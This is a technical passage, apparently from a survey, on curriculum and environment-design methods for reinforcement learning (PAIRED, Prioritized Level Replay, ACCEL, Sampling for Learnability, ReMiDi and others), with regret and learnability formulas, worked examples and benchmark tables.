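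They also show that the minimax objective can permit a policy that pursues the wrong goal when the best achievable return on some levels is low. This is the equilibrium problem again, since the worst case then hardly distinguishes the corner policy from one that looks for the cheese. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization than domain randomization was, but did not always find a minimax regret policy.

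### Estimating regret with hints

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a hint instead of an antagonist to estimate the best achievable score. A language model writes small games as computer programs and then plays them. For each game, it also writes a short hint, which can describe a strategy but can't give the answer. The model plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without, and the difference in average return is the estimate of regret. If the game is impossible, the hint doesn't help and the difference is zero.

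Liu and colleagues prove that at every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise, the model plays every valid game optimally without the hint. The proof assumes that a hint always enables the best possible play, and that training can teach the model to play equally well without it. Real hints can be worse than the proof assumes. For the two smaller of their three models, the measured regret was below zero for long stretches, probably because some hints misled the model.

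During training, regret made up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depended on how often the model won without the hint, and the designer got all of it when that rate was between 0.4 and 0.6. The running example suggests why this second part is useful. On one of the paper's games, the model's average return was 0 without the hint and 1 with it. That regret is very high, but if every unaided attempt scored 0, the game gave the model no gradient, just like Hard.

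The largest model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3 with the combined reward. It reached 55.9 when the designer's reward was instead the distance between the model's score on a game and its recent average for that skill. This alternative replaced both the regret and win-rate terms, so the comparison doesn't show how much regret contributed. The smaller models also improved, by 5.2 and 5.7 points, even though their regret estimates were often negative, which the method counts as zero. In those runs, much of the benefit may have come from the win-rate term or other parts of the system.

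## Can useful environments be selected by score instead of built by an adversary?

PAIRED's adversary must learn to build levels one object at a time, with a single reward when each level is finished. A simpler approach generates random levels, tries the learner on each, and keeps those with high scores for usefulness. No adversary needs training, and the choice of levels can change as soon as the scores do. However, the approach depends entirely on the score, and the most widely used scores turned out to favour levels the learner had already mastered.

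### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, developed the method (PLR) for games in which a program builds each level from a number, the seed. The training system can't control what the program builds, but it can return to a level by reusing its seed. Before each episode, PLR either draws a new level or replays an old one. Afterwards it scores the level by estimating how much the learner could gain from playing it again.

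The score relies on the learner's *value function* V, a second output of the neural network that predicts the return from the current state onwards. The prediction error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and is positive when the step goes better than predicted. PLR adds up the errors from each step to the end of the episode, with later errors counting for less, and averages the absolute size of these sums over the T steps:

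score = (1/T) · Σₜ | Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ · δₖ |

The inner sum starts at k = t, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on later errors shrinks. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a similar, older method for choosing which single steps of past experience to learn from. Ideally, it would choose them by expected learning progress, but it uses the size of the prediction error instead.

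A level gets a low score if the learner always fails it or always solves it in the same way, because the learner soon predicts the result correctly. Levels at the limit of the learner's ability score higher, because its results vary and its predictions are often wrong. In the running example, Hard and Impossible both score near zero, so PLR doesn't select Hard until practice on other levels lets the learner solve it occasionally. POET needed hand-set thresholds to get a similar effect.

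PLR ranks the levels by score and replays each with probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). In the later maze experiments β was 0.3, which makes the top level about ten times as likely to be replayed as the second. Scores go out of date as the learner changes, so PLR chooses some of the replays, 30% in the mazes, with probability proportional to the time since the learner last played each level.

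On a benchmark of 16 video games with 200 training levels each, PLR significantly outperformed uniform sampling on unseen levels in 10 games. Combining PLR with the previous leading method, which alters the images the learner sees, raised test returns by more than 76% over standard training.

### Why train on less data?

In the original version, the learner also trains on each new random level before anyone knows whether the level is useful. Jiang and colleagues, in the 2021 study that produced the ten minimax runs described earlier, analysed this as a game with two teachers. One supplies random levels and the other replays the levels with the highest regret. If a share q of the training comes from the second teacher, and D is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, then at a Nash equilibrium the learner's largest regret is at most

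2 · D · (1 − q)

above the smallest possible. With returns between 0 and 1 and q = 0.5, this margin is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With q = 1 it is zero, and the learner has a minimax regret policy.

They also construct a payoff table in which random levels do harm. With one choice of numbers, the table has two special levels and many ordinary ones. A specialist policy scores 1 on one special level and 0 everywhere else. A compromise policy scores 0.6 on one special level, 0 on the other and 0.3 on every ordinary level. Each policy has two versions, one for each special level.

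A learner that picks one of the two specialists at random has a largest regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. But suppose half of its training comes from random levels, nearly all of them ordinary, and the other half is split equally between the two special levels. A specialist then has an average return of 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.25, and a compromise policy has an average return of 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.3. Training therefore favours the compromise policies, and the largest regret rises to 0.7.

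The robust version of PLR removes this influence. The learner still plays new random levels so that the system can score them, but its weights change only after episodes on replayed levels. If half of the episodes are replays, the learner makes half as many updates from the same number of steps. Robust PLR's guarantee, like PAIRED's, holds only at equilibrium, and it assumes that the scores measure regret.

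The absolute prediction error does not, so Jiang and colleagues replaced it with two estimates that need no antagonist. *Positive value loss* (PVL) keeps only the sums that are above zero:

PVL = (1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ · δₖ , 0 )

*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) uses the highest return R_max that the learner has ever had on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) · Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

In both cases, a result better than the learner's own prediction stands in for the best achievable score.

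### Results in mazes and on race tracks

The table adds PLR to the earlier comparison of mean returns on unfamiliar mazes after 250 million training steps. In the last column, the robust version trained for 500 million steps, so it received as many updates as the original.

| Test maze | Random levels | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, 500M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
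| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Mean of all eight mazes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Both versions of PLR also needed well under 250 million steps to surpass the results that Dennis and colleagues reported in 2020 for PAIRED trained for 3 billion steps. That experiment used a different view and wall limit, but PAIRED also did worse than PLR under equal conditions. PLR's advantage over random levels is smaller in computing time than the table suggests, because 250 million steps took about 40 hours with random levels, 100 with PLR and 160 with PAIRED.

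Random generation can supply a curriculum because randomly placed walls occasionally force a long detour, and PLR keeps the mazes where this happens. The shortest paths in the replayed mazes grew steadily longer, although the generator never changed. The robust learner learned an approximate right-hand rule, a general strategy for solving mazes.

The same methods trained a simulated racing car on random closed tracks and tested it on 20 copies of Formula One circuits. The mean score was 341 with random tracks, 19 with PAIRED, 408 with PLR and 534 with robust PLR. Robust PLR again made only half as many updates as PLR. Adding replay to PAIRED raised its score to 293, still below random tracks.

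Selection can only choose from the levels the generator produces. Jiang and colleagues expect random search to fail in larger and more complicated environments, where it may almost never produce a useful level.

### Editing the best levels

ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, builds new levels by editing old ones. In the mazes, it starts with empty rooms. After the learner has trained on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to a copy of it, such as adding or removing walls or moving the goal. It then tests the learner on the edited copy without training on it, and keeps the copy if the learner's estimated regret is high enough.

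Editing good levels to find more of them relies on similar levels having similar regret. This doesn't always hold, since adding a single wall can block the path to the goal. But such an edit wastes only one test, because a level the learner cannot solve should get a low score and be discarded. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes two rules for choosing which replayed levels to edit. One picks the levels with the highest estimated regret minus return, which favors levels where the learner does badly and has much to gain.

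In the maze tests, ACCEL learners solved nearly all the mazes, averaged over the middle half of the results, while PLR learners solved fewer than 80%. ACCEL had an estimated 80% probability of doing better than PLR. Its training mazes also had many more walls and longer solutions than those of the other methods. Part of the advantage may come from starting with empty rooms, since only ACCEL was designed to give its learner an easy start. The margin was much smaller in the reimplementation by Coward and colleagues.

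ACCEL selects environments by estimated regret instead of POET's hand-set score range of 50 to 300. On the two-legged walker, it reached courses about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05% of the environment steps, on one graphics processor. This comparison covers only the complexity of the courses. The researchers left a comparison with population-based methods to future work because of the computing it would require.

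### What do the scores measure?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether these estimates pick out levels the learner can learn from. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot uses laser distance readings to drive to a goal through an 11-by-11-metre map. Using a learner trained with PLR and MaxMC, they collected 2,500 random levels, 250 in each tenth of the range of success rates. They compared each level's scores with its success rate p and its *learnability*, p(1 − p).

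MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as useful ones. The levels the methods stored during training had the same problem. The figures below are averages over training in three runs, and the highest possible learnability is 0.25.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
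|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stored by PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Random sample, selected by learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

In the last two rows, the levels that PLR and ACCEL kept were easier for their learners than random levels were for the learner trained on them. These methods avoid the impossible levels that a minimax adversary builds, but a level that the learner always solves also gives it no gradient.

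Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because a robot with a limited view can't predict well how it will do on a particular map. The running example shows how this would distort the scores. For simplicity, if we set γ and λ to 1 and consider only the first step, the inner sum in PVL is the episode's return minus V. If V equals the true success rate p, a success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p and happens with probability p, so PVL averages p(1 − p), which is the learnability. MaxMC is then 1 − p, the true regret, on any level the learner has ever solved.

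Now suppose that the learner can't tell the levels apart at the start and predicts 0.3, its average success rate, on all of them:

| Level | PVL, exact V | MaxMC, exact V | PVL, V = 0.3 | MaxMC, V = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

PVL now equals 0.7 times the success rate, so it ranks Easy far above Medium. MaxMC no longer distinguishes them. Impossible still gets a low score on both measures, which may be why the fault was easy to miss.

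To test regret separately from its estimates, Rutherford and colleagues scored levels by 1 − p, the learner's failure rate, and sampled only solvable levels, which comes close to true regret. In single-robot JaxNav, a learner trained this way performed as well as one trained with their own method. They report that the same score performed poorly when the sample also included unsolvable levels, but they give no figures for this. The score ranks levels exactly as a minimax adversary would, so this is one of the most direct tests of how unsolvable levels affect the minimax objective. The robot also earns small rewards for getting closer to the goal, so it can learn something even from levels it never completes.

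### Sampling for Learnability

The paper's own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), ranks levels directly by p(1 − p). In the running example, Easy scores 0.09, Medium scores 0.21, and Hard and Impossible both score 0.

Rutherford and colleagues give three reasons for this formula. First, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and provides something to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product roughly measures expected improvement. Second, the product is the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. This variance is the σ² in the gradient bound by Razin and colleagues. Third, Tzannetos and colleagues had already derived the formula for two simple kinds of learner, for which choosing the level with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

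A learner with one weight w and success rate p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) illustrates the connection. The slope of p with respect to w is p(1 − p), so the same small increase in w raises the success rate most at p = 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

Unlike the minimax and regret payoffs, the score can rise as the learner improves. If practice raises the success rate on Medium from 0.3 to 0.5, its learnability goes up from 0.21 to 0.25. The score falls only once the learner solves the level more than half the time.

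In JaxNav, the method works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and let the current learner play each for 2,000 steps without updating its weights.
2. Compute p(1 − p) for each level and keep the 100 highest.
3. Train on levels drawn at random from these 100 for 50 updates, then start again.

In the grid mazes, the method sampled 25,000 levels and kept 1,000. Half of the training levels came from these 1,000, and the other half were new random levels.

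The extra attempts can add little time because the simulators run thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor, and attempts without updates take little compute. In JaxNav with one robot, a run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ordinary PLR and 84 for robust PLR. The added time was more noticeable with four robots, at about 25 hours compared with 18 for ACCEL. On a slow simulator or a real robot, the extra attempts could take longer than the training itself.

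### Testing on the worst levels

Researchers usually test these learners on a few mazes designed by hand. Rutherford and colleagues consider that choice arbitrary, and such a test doesn't show whether the training protects against the worst case. They instead generated 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each learner ten times on every one. They then took the α% of levels on which the learner did worst, ran it on those levels again, and reported the average success rate from the second set of runs. The second set is needed because a learner may do badly on some levels in the first ten attempts only through bad luck.

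They compared SFL with random levels and versions of PLR and ACCEL in four domains, with five or ten runs in each:

| Domain | Result |
|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | SFL better on the worst levels, all methods similar on average over all levels |
| JaxNav, four robots | SFL better than all baselines on random and hand-designed maps |
| Grid mazes | SFL better on the worst levels, most methods similar on hand-designed mazes |
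| XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with changing rules and goals | SFL better than PLR and random levels on both tests |

The gain is thus mostly on the levels where each learner does worst. Learners with similar scores on an ordinary test can differ a good deal on those levels, and reporting only averages could hide this.

Further tests support the explanation that the score was at fault. PLR and ACCEL did better with learnability as their score than with MaxMC, and SFL did worse when it used PVL. The exact shape of the score mattered less. A score that gave equal value to all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than p(1 − p), but still beat the established methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out the levels that the learner always or never solves. In JaxNav, a score that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 did slightly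 better than one that peaked at 0.5, and one that peaked at 0.99 did badly.

The method's formula requires each result to be either a success or a failure, though the researchers suggest substituting the variance of the return where scores are continuous. They tested the method only in environments without random events. It also relies on random generation to produce suitable levels.

The symmetry of p(1 − p) is another weakness. In the earlier PAIRED example, the learner had success rates of 0.95 on Medium and 0.02 on Hard. Their learnabilities are 0.0475 and 0.0196, so SFL would continue with Medium, although the learner has far more left to learn on Hard. SFL would switch only when the success rate on Hard passed 5% or the learner came closer to mastering Medium.

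### Intermediate difficulty and learning progress

The idea of choosing tasks that the learner sometimes solves predates SFL. Rutherford and colleagues trace it to the "goals of intermediate difficulty" that Florensa and colleagues proposed in 2018, and to ProCuRL, the 2023 method by Tzannetos and colleagues that supplied the formula. ProCuRL selects from a fixed, limited pool of tasks to improve average performance on that pool, whereas SFL samples from an almost unlimited supply of levels to improve robustness on new ones.

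Related methods select tasks by *learning progress*, the change in the learner's results over time. Teacher–student curriculum learning, for example, scores a level by the slope of the learner's recent returns on it. Jiang and colleagues compared this method with PLR in their video game experiments.

The two criteria give different scores to a level whose outcome depends on a coin toss. Its success rate stays at 0.5 whatever the learner does, so its learnability is always at the maximum, but its learning progress is zero. However, learning progress is hard to measure. If the learner tries the coin-toss level ten times, practises, and tries it ten times again, the difference between the two success rates has a standard deviation of √(2 · 0.25/10), or about 0.22, so noise would often look like improvement. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 takes 200 attempts before practice and 200 after.

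SHED, the teacher that Li and colleagues reward for progress, reduces the noise by using 10 to 15 evaluation levels. When each learner was limited to 50 training levels, SHED also beat ACCEL in a lunar landing task, on the walker and in mazes. However, the teacher first had to be trained on 50 earlier learners, using about 2,500 levels in all, so the method is mainly useful to someone who trains many learners. The limit also put ACCEL at a disadvantage, since each learner got 1,000 updates, compared with 30,000 in ACCEL's original walker experiment.

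### When useful levels are rare

Two studies from 2026 test what happens when random generation rarely produces the levels that matter. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* adds a key and a locked door to the grid mazes. In most random mazes the learner can ignore both, because another route leads to the goal. The door blocks every route in only a few mazes, and these are the hardest to learn.

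PLR did extremely badly here with either PVL or MaxMC, and SFL also did poorly. The paper suggests that learnability loses information because it depends only on how an episode ends. The formula p(1 − p) may also contribute. If the learner solves a maze that requires a key in one of 20 attempts, that maze scores 0.0475, while an ordinary maze that it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09.

The paper's own score, *maximised negative advantage* (MNA), looks for points where an episode takes a turn for the worse. PVL is high when the learner does better than it predicted, whereas a hard level should make it do worse. For a stretch of n steps starting at step t, let Wⱼ be the reward collected in the first j steps plus the predicted value of the state reached, both discounted. The score for the stretch is

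Gₜ = max(W₀, W₁, …, Wₙ) − Wₙ

Suppose the learner reaches a junction where it expects a return of 0.8, then takes a wrong turn into a corridor where it expects 0.2. With no reward on the way and no discounting, the score is 0.6. If the environment has no random events and the predictions are accurate, the learner could have earned 0.8 by acting differently at the junction, so the score is a lower bound on its regret from that point. MNA averages this score over stretches of different lengths and over all steps of the episode.

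Predictions that are too optimistic could give impossible levels a high score, so the method sets the score to zero on any level the learner has never solved. This again treats Hard and Impossible levels alike. With MNA as its score, PLR became the best selection method in the key mazes.

The same paper also returns to an adversary that learns to build levels. This generator, DEGen, creates each part of a maze only when it comes into the learner's view, so it can be rewarded for each part instead of once for the whole maze at the end. In ordinary mazes, DEGen did about as well as the selection methods, while a generator that built the whole maze in advance did much worse. DEGen was the best method in the key mazes, and its lead grew when the training mazes increased from 13 by 13 tiles to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Training with DEGen took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL. The weak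 results of earlier learned adversaries therefore seem to come from sparse rewards as well as the choice of objective.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses a language model to write the levels. The target is Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights down through a series of floors. Each level is a short program that sets the starting conditions, changes some of the rules and defines a goal. An early level might give the learner a workbench and useful materials that a later version removes.

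To create a level, DiCode first chooses an earlier one as a parent. A level can be a parent if the learner solves it at least half the time but solves every level already derived from it less than a quarter of the time. DiCode samples from these candidates in proportion to their learnability, p(1 − p). The language model then reads the parent's description and the learner's results, and writes a variant. DiCode also uses learnability to choose which older levels to replay. In every update, a fifth of the training takes place in the real game.

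After 2 billion steps in Craftax, DiCode's mean return over eight runs was 48.55. The strongest baseline, ordinary training on freshly generated worlds without a curriculum, reached 41.59. PLR and SFL did no better than that baseline, probably because they could choose only the seed, which changes the terrain but not the skills the game requires. DiCode's learners defeated one late-game enemy in about 15% of episodes and another in 11%, while all the baselines stayed at 0%.

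| Version of DiCode | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smallest language model (30 instead of 235 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| No parent level or learner's results in the prompt | 41.12 |

Choosing parents by learnability accounts for only about 2 of the 7 points gained, but without it success against the two late enemies fell below 1%. Being able to change the starting conditions and rules mattered more, as did information about the learner. A success rate also reflects a level's difficulty only if the learner pursues the level's goal. Craftax rewards many simple activities, such as eating, so a learner could collect these rewards and ignore the goal, making an easy level look hard. DiCode therefore gives a large bonus for reaching the goal. The researchers acknowledge the coin-toss problem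 and suggest adding learning progress to the score.

### Levels with a known order of difficulty

A score may be unnecessary where someone already knows which levels are harder. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, assume that small changes, such as adding one to five walls, make a level harder. Their method, PATH, follows many paths of increasingly hard levels at once. It moves to the next level on a path when the learner's average return passes a threshold, and abandons the path if this takes too long. Later in training, it gives more practice to levels with a high PVL.

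PATH solved 98% of ten hand-designed mazes on average, compared with about 80% for ACCEL and PLR. PATH never reached its later stage in these runs, so the result came from random paths and a test of mastery, without any estimate of regret. The differences were small on 1,000 random mazes, where training on random levels solved 95.0%, ACCEL 97.6%, PLR 97.7% and PATH 99.4%.

The walker needed both stages. On 1,000 random courses, many probably too hard for any of the learners, PATH solved 11%, ACCEL 4%, PLR 2% and random training 1%. Random paths covered the easier courses quickly, but when Liu and Chen continued with them alone, the learner's results on courses with gaps levelled off and the training courses became repetitive instead of harder. Selection by PVL from the beginning was slower at first, but it kept finding harder courses, and the learner kept improving and eventually overtook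 the one trained on random paths.

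## Can training on regret stall as well?

Training on regret removes the adversary's incentive to build impossible levels, but it can still stall. The antagonist may stop improving, so the learner only has to match a mediocre agent. Some regret may also be impossible for any policy to remove, and the adversary can keep building only the levels that produce it. Finally, the guarantees for regret apply at an equilibrium, which training may never reach.

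### When the antagonist stops improving

PAIRED measures regret against the antagonist, so its estimate can be no better than that agent. Gur and colleagues point out that if the antagonist gets stuck, the adversary can't continue to train the learner. In the running example, suppose the antagonist stays at its earlier success rates while the learner overtakes it on Easy and Medium:

| Level | Learner | Stuck antagonist | Antagonist minus learner | Half the absolute difference |
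|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.015 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary's payoff is now highest on Hard and Impossible, as under minimax. The best settings in the 2020 maze experiment replaced negative estimates with zero. That removes the incentive to choose impossible levels, but it also gives all four levels the same payoff, so the adversary has no incentive to choose any other level either.

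The table compares average returns, but PAIRED uses the antagonist's best episode, which keeps the payoff for Medium positive for longer. This only delays the problem, because the payoff for Hard can't rise above zero until the antagonist solves it.

### Measuring regret against the best agent

Flexible PAIRED, a variant with no fixed antagonist, lets the two agents swap roles. Each plays the level once, and whichever does better counts as the antagonist. With returns R_A and R_P, the estimate is

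Regret ≈ max(R_A, R_P) − (R_A + R_P)/2 = |R_A − R_P| / 2

The regret can never be negative. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to average returns, and Medium again has the highest payoff. Both agents train on the ordinary reward, so the weaker one practises in environments where it is behind the other agent.

As in plain PAIRED, luck adds to the payoff. If solving a level earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, two agents that each solve it with probability p give an expected payoff of p(1 − p), which is the level's learnability. Levels that neither agent ever solves still give a payoff of zero.

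The same idea extends to a population of K agents:

Regret ≈ max(R₁, …, R_K) − (R₁ + … + R_K)/K

The 2020 maze study tried both versions. Both did worse than plain PAIRED but still transferred better to unfamiliar mazes than minimax or random training did. The researchers suspected that the antagonist and the adversary coordinated less well. PAIRED's main guarantee assumes that the two act as a team, which is difficult if the agent playing the antagonist keeps changing.

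Gur and colleagues found the opposite on websites. Their adversary assembled sites from 40 kinds of element. The agent had to use 26 of them correctly, such as a name field, and the other 14 were mostly distractions. The test sites covered logging in, entering an address, entering payment details, booking a flight and shopping, each at four levels of difficulty. Plain PAIRED failed to learn, while Flexible PAIRED improved considerably. One reason they give for the failure is that two separate agents earn very similar rewards early in training, so the regret is close to zero and the adversary learns little.

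Both results can be right. In the mazes, plain PAIRED already produced a curriculum, so the flexible version had little to fix and lost coordination. On the websites, plain PAIRED never began to make progress. This explanation is inferred from two quite different environments, and neither study tested it.

### Tying complexity to the agents' results

Changing the antagonist doesn't help when every agent fails. Gur and colleagues therefore added a budget. At each step the adversary can add an element or skip, and training also minimises

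R · Σᵢ log π(skip at step i)

where R is the return of the best agent. The logarithm of a probability is never positive. When R is negative, the product is smallest if the adversary always skips, so the sites become simpler. When R is positive, the adversary lowers the term by skipping less.

The budget improved both plain and Flexible PAIRED, so the gain on websites did not come only from the new estimate of regret. With both changes, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time on the easiest test sites. The share of elements that the agent had to use started at around 60% and rose during training. A fixed schedule that gradually filled the sites did better than Flexible PAIRED at first, but its results later fell because it kept adding elements regardless of what the agents could do.

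A follow-up explains why regret alone may provide no curriculum on such tasks. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, consider a chain of N states with a reward only at the far end. Every chain is solvable, and the best policy always earns 1. The regret is then

1 − (learner's return)

so maximising regret is the same as minimising the learner's return. An adversary with perfect knowledge of regret would act as a minimax adversary and keep making the chain longer. The chance of reaching the end by random exploration falls exponentially with N. If each extra state halves it, ten more states reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The adversary has no reason to begin with short chains because, unlike the maze reward, this reward has no bonus for speed.

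Their system, CoDE, combines two rewards for the adversary. The regret term compares the best agent's average return over several episodes with the population's average. Averaging first reduces the part of the payoff that comes from luck. The difficulty term is

( 1[R > β] − 1[R < δ] ) · N / N_max

where R is the best agent's score, N is the number of elements, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The designer sets the thresholds β for success and δ for failure.

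Suppose a site can have up to 20 elements. On a site with 5 elements, the adversary gains 0.25 if the best agent succeeds and loses 0.25 if it fails. On a site with 15 elements, the adversary gains or loses 0.75. If the best agent succeeds on 90% of the small sites, the adversary's expected reward is 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.2. If the agent succeeds on only 40% of the large ones, the expected reward is −0.2 · 0.75 = −0.15. The adversary therefore does better with small sites until the agents improve.

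CoDE's agents solved the hardest web tasks about 90% of the time, four times the rate of the strongest baseline. Like POET, the method depends on hand-set thresholds. It also needs a count that reflects difficulty. The number of elements on a web page does this reasonably well, but the number of walls in a maze doesn't, since just two walls can close off the goal.

### A learner that falls behind

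Training can also stall while the antagonist is doing well. In the car-racing experiment, where the adversary draws a track through up to 12 control points, Jiang and colleagues noticed that PAIRED's tracks became simpler over time. The adversary had found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the learner ended up driving badly even on easy tracks.

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues documented this breakdown in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023). The first tracks exploited the learner's weaknesses so heavily that it never recovered. Track complexity fell sharply after about 2 million steps. After 5 million steps, the learner still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily, although both agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same tracks.

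The estimate of regret can be accurate in such a case. If the learner solves Easy 10% of the time and the antagonist 95%, the estimated regret is 0.85 and the true regret is 0.9. The adversary keeps building Easy because its payoff stays high for as long as the learner fails to improve, and the payoff doesn't measure whether practice on Easy still helps.

Mediratta and colleagues tried several repairs, including an *entropy bonus*, which is a reward for varied choices. The entropy of a policy is −Σ p log p over the probabilities p of its actions. An adversary that places an object on any of 169 tiles with equal probability has an entropy of log 169, or about 5.1, and one that always picks the same tile has an entropy of 0. Without the bonus, the maze adversary's entropy collapsed during training and it built a narrow range of mazes. The agents also received an entropy bonus, smaller than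 the adversary's.

Another fix is to have the learner copy the antagonist, which can already solve the level. Training adds a penalty to the learner's usual loss for the distance between the two agents' action probabilities. In the two-way version, the antagonist copies the learner too.

On the Formula One circuits, the entropy bonus was enough to prevent the breakdown. Together with two-way copying, it beat robust PLR by a clear margin over ten runs. Results in mazes with 25 walls were more mixed. The figures are average success rates in 12 test mazes, over five runs.

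| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 |
| PAIRED with one-way copying | 0.18 |
| PAIRED with two-way copying | 0.18 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 0.45 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and two-way copying | 0.39 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and one-way copying | 0.59 |
| Robust PLR | 0.64 |

Copying helped here only in one direction and only with the bonus. In mazes with up to 60 walls, the bonus worked best without copying. The entropy bonus is therefore the most dependable of these fixes, while whether copying helps depends on the environment. But in the 2020 maze study, a search over entropy settings for the adversary had ended at zero, so even the bonus may need to be retuned for each set-up.

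Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the adversary's neural network with ACCEL's random editing, and scored levels by the difference in performance between the two agents. In the mazes, this version did worse than the entropy bonus. On the two-legged walker, it did better than plain PAIRED but worse than ACCEL itself, which scores levels by prediction errors. Replacing the trained adversary therefore solved only part of the problem.

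### Regret that no policy can remove

Even when regret is measured exactly, training on it can focus entirely on levels where the learner has nothing left to learn. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. In their example, two T-shaped mazes look identical, but the goal is hidden on the left in one and on the right in the other. The learner has to guess, and it earns 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for the wrong one.

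If it goes left with probability q, its regrets are

goal on the left: 1 − (2q − 1) = 2 − 2q

goal on the right: 1 − (1 − 2q) = 2q

The larger of the two is at least 1, and equals 1 only when q is one half. This minimum is *irreducible regret*, since a policy could do better on either maze but not on both.

The adversary can also build ordinary mazes that pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The regret there is at most 0.9, even for a learner that always fails. At equilibrium, the adversary builds each T-maze half the time and never builds an ordinary maze. The learner's average return against this mixture is

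½ · (2q − 1) + ½ · (1 − 2q) = 0

for every q, so its expected gradient is zero. A policy that guesses evenly in the T-mazes and never solves an ordinary maze is a minimax regret policy, and so is one that guesses evenly and solves them all. Minimax regret doesn't distinguish between them, much as maximin doesn't distinguish between policies when some level defeats them all.

A smaller irreducible regret lets training go further before it stalls. If the T-mazes gave rewards of 0.45 and −0.45, their irreducible regret would be 0.45. The adversary would build ordinary mazes until the learner's regret on them also fell to 0.45, at a success rate of 50%. After that, T-mazes would give the adversary more regret than ordinary mazes. Selecting levels by learnability would not solve the problem, because a T-maze's outcome is like a coin toss, which keeps its learnability score at the maximum.

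### Refining the objective

Beukman and colleagues propose to solve a sequence of games instead of one:

1. Find the equilibrium of the ordinary regret game, and note which levels the adversary uses.
2. Fix the learner's behaviour in every situation that can arise when it plays those levels.
3. Solve the regret game again on the remaining levels. The learner may change its behaviour only in situations that step 2 left open.
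4. Repeat until some adversary has used every level.

In the example, the learner first settles on guessing evenly in the T-mazes. The next adversary can choose only ordinary mazes, so the learner practises those. It keeps guessing evenly wherever its observations could have come from a T-maze.

The result is formally called a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy. The learner's regret on earlier levels can't change, because its behaviour there is fixed. Its largest regret on the remaining levels can't rise, because it could always keep its previous policy. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy, but it may not be the best possible on the later levels. For example, if an ordinary maze begins with the same view as a T-maze, the learner has to act as it would in the T-maze until the two look different.

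In theory, ReMiDi, the algorithm that implements this idea, needs to find many exact equilibria. In practice, Beukman and colleagues use a small number of stores of high-regret levels, such as four, and train on each for a fixed number of steps before starting the next. Each new store excludes any level on which the learner's whole episode could also have occurred on an earlier level. One network plays all the levels, but training updates its weights using only the parts of an episode that could not have occurred on earlier levels, which approximately preserves what it learned before.

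The method requires determining whether a given sequence of observations and actions could occur on earlier levels. The researchers could compute this exactly in their test environments. In other environments, a system would probably have to learn to estimate it.

### Tests with hidden information

A simple table of levels, observations and rewards shows the effect most clearly. Ordinary regret training found the best action on every level when each had its own observation. But when pairs of levels shared an observation, the adversary soon built only the two levels with the highest regret, and the learner never found the best achievable behaviour on the others. ReMiDi found that behaviour on all of them. These tests used 50 runs, and the tests below used ten.

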